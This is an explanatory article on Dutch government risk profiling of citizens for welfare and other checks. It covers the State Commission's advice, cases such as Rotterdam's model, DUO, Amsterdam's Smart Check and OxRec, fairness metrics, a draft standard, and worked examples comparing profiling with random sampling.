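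The condition for starting again also changed. In May the government had to show that profiling was necessary and proportionate. In June it had to guarantee that profiling works better than other methods and has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. A literal guarantee may be impossible, because an agency can hardly promise that a model will never discriminate once circumstances change. The comparison with other methods is more practical, because random checks would give the agency a baseline for judging its profile.

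The commission noted that the government had done too little with many similar recommendations from earlier inquiries, so it asked the cabinet to appoint a small committee to monitor what happens to the commission's recommendations and report every year. Under its founding decree, the commission ceases to exist once it delivers its final advice.

### The equality duty and equality data

The commission proposed the equality duty in an earlier report, published in September 2025. Anti-discrimination law mostly sets out what the government must not do, and victims have to complain afterwards. This approach works badly when an apparently neutral system disadvantages a group and no individual can see the pattern. Under the proposed duty, public bodies would assess in advance how laws, policies and systems affect different groups, consult the people concerned, and monitor and report the results.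 The commission drew on British and Irish experience, drafted a legal text and worked out three models of supervision. The lower house had already asked the government in July 2025 to start work on such a duty.

Public bodies would need equality data to carry it out, meaning data broken down by protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, sex or disability, to find and reduce unequal treatment. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme supports collecting such data if people explicitly consent and participate fully in the resulting policies. It cites European guidelines that recommend letting people state their own identity and giving communities a say in how their data are used.

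Asking for consent protects people who have good reason to distrust the government, but it also makes discrimination harder to measure. If refusing to share ethnicity is common among the people an agency checks most often, the results could hide the inequality it is looking for. The Institute for Human Rights avoided this problem in 2022 by using records on all recipients. The interim report does not explain how an agency that relies on voluntary data could prove that its profile has no discriminatory effects. In June the commission asked for a national strategy to settle who may collect equality data, for what purposes and to what standard. The strategy would also cover the outcomes of government checks.

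### Ghebreab's own account

Ghebreab explained the advice in an interview with his university, the UvA. He said that government bodies had continued to profile despite repeated warnings from supervisors, and called this "untenable". He thought they found profiling attractive because it appears to let them catch many offenders with limited staff. Political pressure to tackle fraud and general optimism about technology reinforced that idea.

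His main example was the benefits scandal, in which he said the authorities had used "(dual) nationality" to decide who was high risk. This description fits the fraud investigations but not the risk classification model, which treated dual nationals as Dutch. He also mentioned the checks on student grants, which selected students with a migration background more often.

Ghebreab said these cases were probably only the "tip of the iceberg", because much profiling takes place out of sight and government registration lags behind. A 2025 report by the consultancy KPMG supports his suspicion. It found that another system, a risk analysis model used by the tax authority, the benefits office and customs, had processed data on second nationalities, and that staff had regularly searched it by postcode and surname. Nobody can estimate how many more cases there are, because so much of the profiling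 is hidden.

Ghebreab went further than the commission on effectiveness. The interim report says that evidence for profiling is often missing, especially in comparison with random samples. Ghebreab told the UvA that scientific research shows random sampling to be "just as effective, if not more effective". A lack of evidence for profiling does not show that random sampling works as well, so his claim needs its own support, and he named no studies in the interview.

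He also defined success more broadly, to include justice, well-being and trust in government as well as the number of fraudsters caught. His alternatives were random sampling or, where possible, full checks, along with better ways to pick up signals and additional research. Like the commission, he left room for a restart if the government first shows that profiling is effective and does not discriminate.

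### Supportive uses in 2022 and 2026

In 2022 Ghebreab wanted the law to leave room for uses of data that help people. He told the Eerste Kamer he hoped that government and legislation would focus more on such uses of algorithms, and perhaps less on their negative consequences for certain groups. The interim report starts largely from those consequences.

The commission accepts using data to study inequality, and mentions an algorithm that searches job advertisements for discriminatory wording without classifying job seekers. But it considers supportive profiling, which classifies people to decide whom to help, inadvisable for now. Even to help people, it says, the government could distinguish directly by race or nationality only in very exceptional cases.

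The reasons for the call are mostly practical. Agencies have too little control over the effects of profiling, are not open about it and do not involve citizens enough. They cannot always tell beforehand whether a profile will be used to support or punish people, because another official may later use the same data for enforcement. Profiling would again focus most on people who depend on public services, although the government could often help them more directly.

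Ghebreab's refugee placement project would probably count as supportive profiling under the commission's definition. The May 2026 reasoning implies that the government should not introduce such a system yet. The final report is slightly more open to supportive profiling, listing it as a possible exception to random sampling, with safeguards for participation, transparency and legal protection.

That exception is closer to what Ghebreab asked for in 2022. The UvA interview dealt with enforcement, and he did not discuss supportive profiling or his earlier position in it. The two positions are also compatible, since someone can want the law to permit supportive uses and still think today's agencies are not ready for them.

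## Can profiling be made fair, and does it work better than chance?

Ghebreab and the State Commission would let the government resume profiling only if it can show that a profile works and does not discriminate. The government maintains that profiling can already meet the legal standard when officials follow the rules.

### The government's case

The interior minister set out that position in December 2021, in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2021). The minister wrote that agencies have too few staff to check everyone, so they select people whose characteristics are associated with a higher risk of violations. The minister added that profiles can also help applicants, for instance by preventing incorrect applications.

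Defenders can go further and argue that profiling spares honest people. Every check takes up an honest person's time and causes worry, and some delay a payment. If a profile finds the same number of violations with fewer checks, fewer honest people go through this. Choosing random sampling means deliberately giving up that benefit.

The minister also argued that the law already sets strict limits. Following the Institute for Human Rights, the letter listed three kinds of profile that can never be justified:

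- a profile aimed at a single origin or nationality;
- a profile in which race is the only or decisive criterion;
- a profile that distinguishes directly by race in social security or other social protection.

Elsewhere, an agency needs very weighty reasons to use criteria related to origin. The minister acknowledged that European case law almost never accepts them, but saw no basis for a complete ban.

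These limits were not fully settled. The Institute held that origin may play no part in social security profiles. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, allowed its use if origin was not the only criterion and there was an objective justification.

Privacy law adds a condition about human involvement, which two junior ministers explained in July 2025 in their answers to an MP, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025). They wrote, based on advice from the data protection authority, that an agency needs no specific law for automated risk selection if it uses the result only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information, and if a person meaningfully intervenes before anything happens to the citizen. That person has to understand how the selection works and check whether its underlying assumption holds in the particular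 case. The benefits office would have failed this test because its reviewers did not learn why the model had given a high score.

Enforcement is the weak point in this defence. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme notes that the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2024 that agencies assess their own AI systems and have an incentive to rate the risks as minimal. In 2024 the data protection authority placed the tax authority under intensified supervision for five years, but a parliamentary inquiry found the regulator short of staff. In the same July 2025 answers, the junior ministers refused to publish all central government profiling algorithms, so outsiders have to trust that agencies follow the rules. The ministers considered a full inventory unnecessary after the regulator's advice and pointed to the algorithm register instead.

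The cabinet had not answered the May 2026 report by mid-October. In Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme juni 2026* (2026), dated 2 July, interior minister Pieter Heerma promised to include profiling in a single response to the commission's final report, but could not say when it would come. Senators asked former commission members on 29 September what had happened to their recommendations, according to Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026). The commission's former chair, Joyce Sylvester, thought government organisations were willing to work on the subject. The minister's next update, Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026), was still about planning the response.

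### Rotterdam and the student grant checks

Gabriel Geiger led an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports into welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries. According to the Pulitzer Center, the team requested source code, data and technical documents under freedom of information laws, and obtained enough to test one Dutch machine learning model for bias.

Rotterdam used that model from 2017 to 2021 to score about 30,000 people on social assistance and decide whom to investigate. Its developers trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations and gave it 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED tested the model by varying people's characteristics, and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score.

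Language is an obvious proxy for origin. The journalists' method shows how the model treated different people, but it cannot show how often those people broke the rules, because the city had not chosen the investigations behind the training data at random.

The education agency DUO used a much simpler tool for its student grant checks. It gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Origin was not a criterion, yet students with a non-European migration background were overrepresented in the checks. In 2024, DUO apologised for indirect discrimination.

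DUO's profile discriminated without complicated AI, since an official could work out a student's score by hand. Distance from the parental home was plainly relevant to what DUO was checking, but an objective justification requires more than relevance. The foundation Algorithm Audit found that DUO had not sufficiently examined the alternatives to its algorithm.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

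Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, screened new applications for social assistance and selected those that seemed to need further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and published their account in June 2025.

The developers chose a type of model whose scores they could explain, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out nationality, sex and age. Tests on past cases nevertheless showed that the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team then gave some past cases more influence in the training data and others less, until the difference shrank.

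In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications for three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

The Smart Check pilot is the best Dutch evidence on whether careful design can make a welfare profile fair, and it is discouraging. A correction that worked on old cases did not work on new applicants. But this is one pilot, and the city found the bias and stopped before putting the model into regular use, which a defender of profiling could reasonably call a success for testing. The pilot also compared Smart Check with caseworkers, so it does not show how the model would have done against random selection.

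### The probation service's OxRec

The probation service used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, about 44,000 times a year to estimate the chance that someone would reoffend. In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that it had software errors, wrong numbers and badly outdated data. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the tool had also been developed for a different population.

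OxRec contained proxies that could disadvantage people with a migration background. The probation service received warnings about this in 2020 but took no concrete measures in the following years. The inspectorate concluded that the service had not met the conditions for an objective justification and that anti-discrimination law prohibited the tool. The service stopped using it immediately.

Random sampling, Ghebreab's main remedy, works for deciding whom to check. It cannot replace a tool like this, because a probation officer has to advise on each person they see. The alternative to the tool is professional judgement, which may also be biased.

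These four cases show that profiling can discriminate even with the usual technical precautions, including using simple rules, removing sensitive variables and correcting for bias. They cannot be used to estimate how often profiling fails, because journalists and inspectors tend to look where they suspect a problem, and harmless profiles rarely make the news.

### What fairness metrics can and cannot settle

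The Institute for Human Rights asked Eindhoven University of Technology whether statistics could do the job more reliably, and published the resulting study, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, in March 2026. Hilde Weerts (2026) reviewed the research and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. Weerts was also one of the outside experts who commented on the State Commission's draft.

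A fairness metric measures how differently a model treats groups. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Other metrics compare error rates, such as the false positive rate, which is the share of rule-abiding people whom the model wrongly selects.

A model can satisfy one of these metrics and fail another. A perfect model would select every violator and nobody else. If 10 percent of group B and 5 percent of group A break the rules, it would select twice as large a share of B and fail demographic parity, even though its false positive rate would be zero in both groups. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, because the data can't settle that question.

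Weerts concludes that metrics partly overlap with the legal test for discrimination but can never replace it. Metrics alone are also never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. Much depends on whether a false positive leads to a short phone call or stops a family's benefit, and on whether people can get a wrong decision corrected quickly.

Measurement is still useful, because without figures nobody would have known that Smart Check's bias had changed direction. Agencies often lack the data on origin that tests for bias require, and the Ministerie van BZK is examining how to give all public bodies access to a testing tool from CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau. The minister promised a progress report in early 2027.

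### The draft standard and the dispute over race

A working group under NEN, the Dutch standards institute, has tried to turn these lessons into a technical agreement for profiling algorithms (*Nederlandse Technische Afspraak*, NTA). More than thirty parties from government, business, research and civil society took part. The draft went out for consultation on 23 March 2026, and the agreement was still unfinished when the State Commission reported in May. It is meant to guide developers and users and would not be legally binding.

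Most of the tools above could not have met all the draft's requirements. An agency must show that a profile is suitable and effective, judged by its benefits to society as well as the agency's own targets. It must discuss with the people affected whether profiling is desirable at all. The draft also sets requirements for data quality, the choice of characteristics and the explanation of results. Before making the final decision to use a profile, the agency must test it in practice and have it independently audited.

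The working group could not agree on whether indirect distinction by race can ever be justified. The majority's text implies that an objective justification could exist in theory. The human rights group Amnesty International, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete, which campaigns on ethnic profiling, took the minority position that no such justification exists in practice when the government profiles people for risk, so the standard should not allow for one.

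The majority's position is closer to current law. Past practice gives more support to the minority's, since DUO and the probation service both used profiles that they could not justify. But the minority's rule would exclude most profiles, because few select all groups equally. That may be the right result for benefit fraud, but the rule would permanently end much profiling, which is more than Ghebreab has asked for.

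### Does research favour random sampling?

Ghebreab told the UvA that random sampling works at least as well as profiling. That claim is harder to support than the commission's point about missing proof. Amnesty International's wider review of research on risk profiling also found very little published evidence that profiling works in practice.

Of the studies the commission cites, the closest match for Ghebreab's claim is the American scientist William Press's 2010 article "To catch a terrorist: can ethnic profiling work?" Press studied the search for one rare offender in a crowd, such as a terrorist passing through airports. Officials estimate how likely each person is to be the offender and repeatedly draw people to screen. They keep no record of whom they have screened, so they may screen the same innocent person many times.

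Suppose person *i* has probability pᵢ of being the offender, and each draw selects that person with probability qᵢ. The expected number of screenings needed to find the offender is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everyone. Selecting among N people with equal probability gives N screenings. Selecting people in proportion to their risk also gives N, because every term in the sum equals 1. Selecting them in proportion to the square root of their risk gives the lowest expected number.

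An invented crowd of 100 people shows why. Ten of them each have a 5 percent chance of being the offender, and the other ninety share the remaining 50 percent equally. Random selection takes an average of 100 screenings to find the offender, and so does selection in proportion to risk, because officials so often screen the same ten people again. The square-root rule takes an average of 80 screenings.

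The result is correct, but it depends on officials forgetting whom they have screened. If they keep a list and screen nobody twice, finding the offender takes an average of 50.5 screenings with random selection and 30.5 when they start with the ten high-risk people. A benefits agency keeps files, and it wants to find many violations with a limited number of checks, which is a different task from finding one offender. Press therefore gives a good reason not to profile too heavily, but no evidence that random checks find as many benefit violations as a good profile.

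### A thousand checks, done two ways

A second invented example is closer to welfare. An agency pays 10,000 people, of whom 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. In each group, 5 percent break the rules. The agency can make 1,000 checks, and a check always reveals a violation if there is one. The table compares random selection with two profiles, one that finds twice as many violations as random selection and one with no predictive value. Both profiles select 600 people from group A and 400 from group B.

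| | Random | Profile that works | Profile that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Innocent people checked | 950 | 900 | 950 |
| Innocent people checked in A | 760 (10%) | 530 (7%) | 570 (7.5%) |
| Innocent people checked in B | 190 (10%) | 370 (19.5%) | 380 (20%) |

The profile that works finds 50 more violations than random checks, so it is not generally true that random checks do just as well. But it spares only 50 out of 950 innocent people a check, because nine in ten of the people it selects have done nothing wrong. Innocent people in group B become almost twice as likely to be checked.

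If the agency were content with finding 50 violations, the profile would let it make only about 500 checks, and the number of innocent people checked would fall to about 450. About 185 of them would be in group B, slightly fewer than under random selection. So the argument that profiling spares honest people depends on the agency making fewer checks. An agency under political pressure to catch more fraudsters will probably keep making all 1,000.

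The most important assumption is the profile's success rate. The profile that does not work burdens group B nearly as much but finds no extra violations, and an agency that looks only at its 50 catches would not notice. Another assumption is that every violation means the same thing. If many of the 100 are honest mistakes, the profile may mainly be finding people who struggle with forms, and the agency could help them by making the form clearer.

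The example also assumes that people behave the same whichever method the agency chooses. The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt questioned this in *Against Prediction* (2007), a book about policing and punishment. When officials concentrate on one group, the others can expect fewer checks and may break the rules more often. If profiling cut the violation rate in group B from 5 to 4 percent but raised it in group A from 5 to 5.5 percent, there would be 20 fewer violations in B and 40 more in A. The total would rise even though the agency caught more people.

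Whether this happens depends on how strongly each group responds to checks. Harcourt shows that it can happen, and the commission also calls it a theoretical risk. It probably matters less for welfare than for crime. People who make a mistake on a form are not weighing their chances of getting caught, and recipients who do not know the profile can't tell whether their group is checked less.

Amnesty International goes further and calls a comparison with random selection a superficial measure of effectiveness. It wants governments to prove that acting on predictions produces the social benefit they promise, such as less fraud, beyond catching more violations. This demand is fair because the table counts violations but doesn't show whether they become rarer. The comparison is still useful as a minimum test, because a profile that does no better than chance cannot be justified.

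An agency can test whether profiling works better than chance by selecting one group of people at random and another by profile, then having the same officials check both without knowing how each person was selected. If 1,000 checks in each group found 100 violations by profile and 50 at random, the result would be convincing. A result of 60 against 50 could easily be luck, and even if it were real, ten extra violations would be a weak justification for checking innocent people in group B twice as often.
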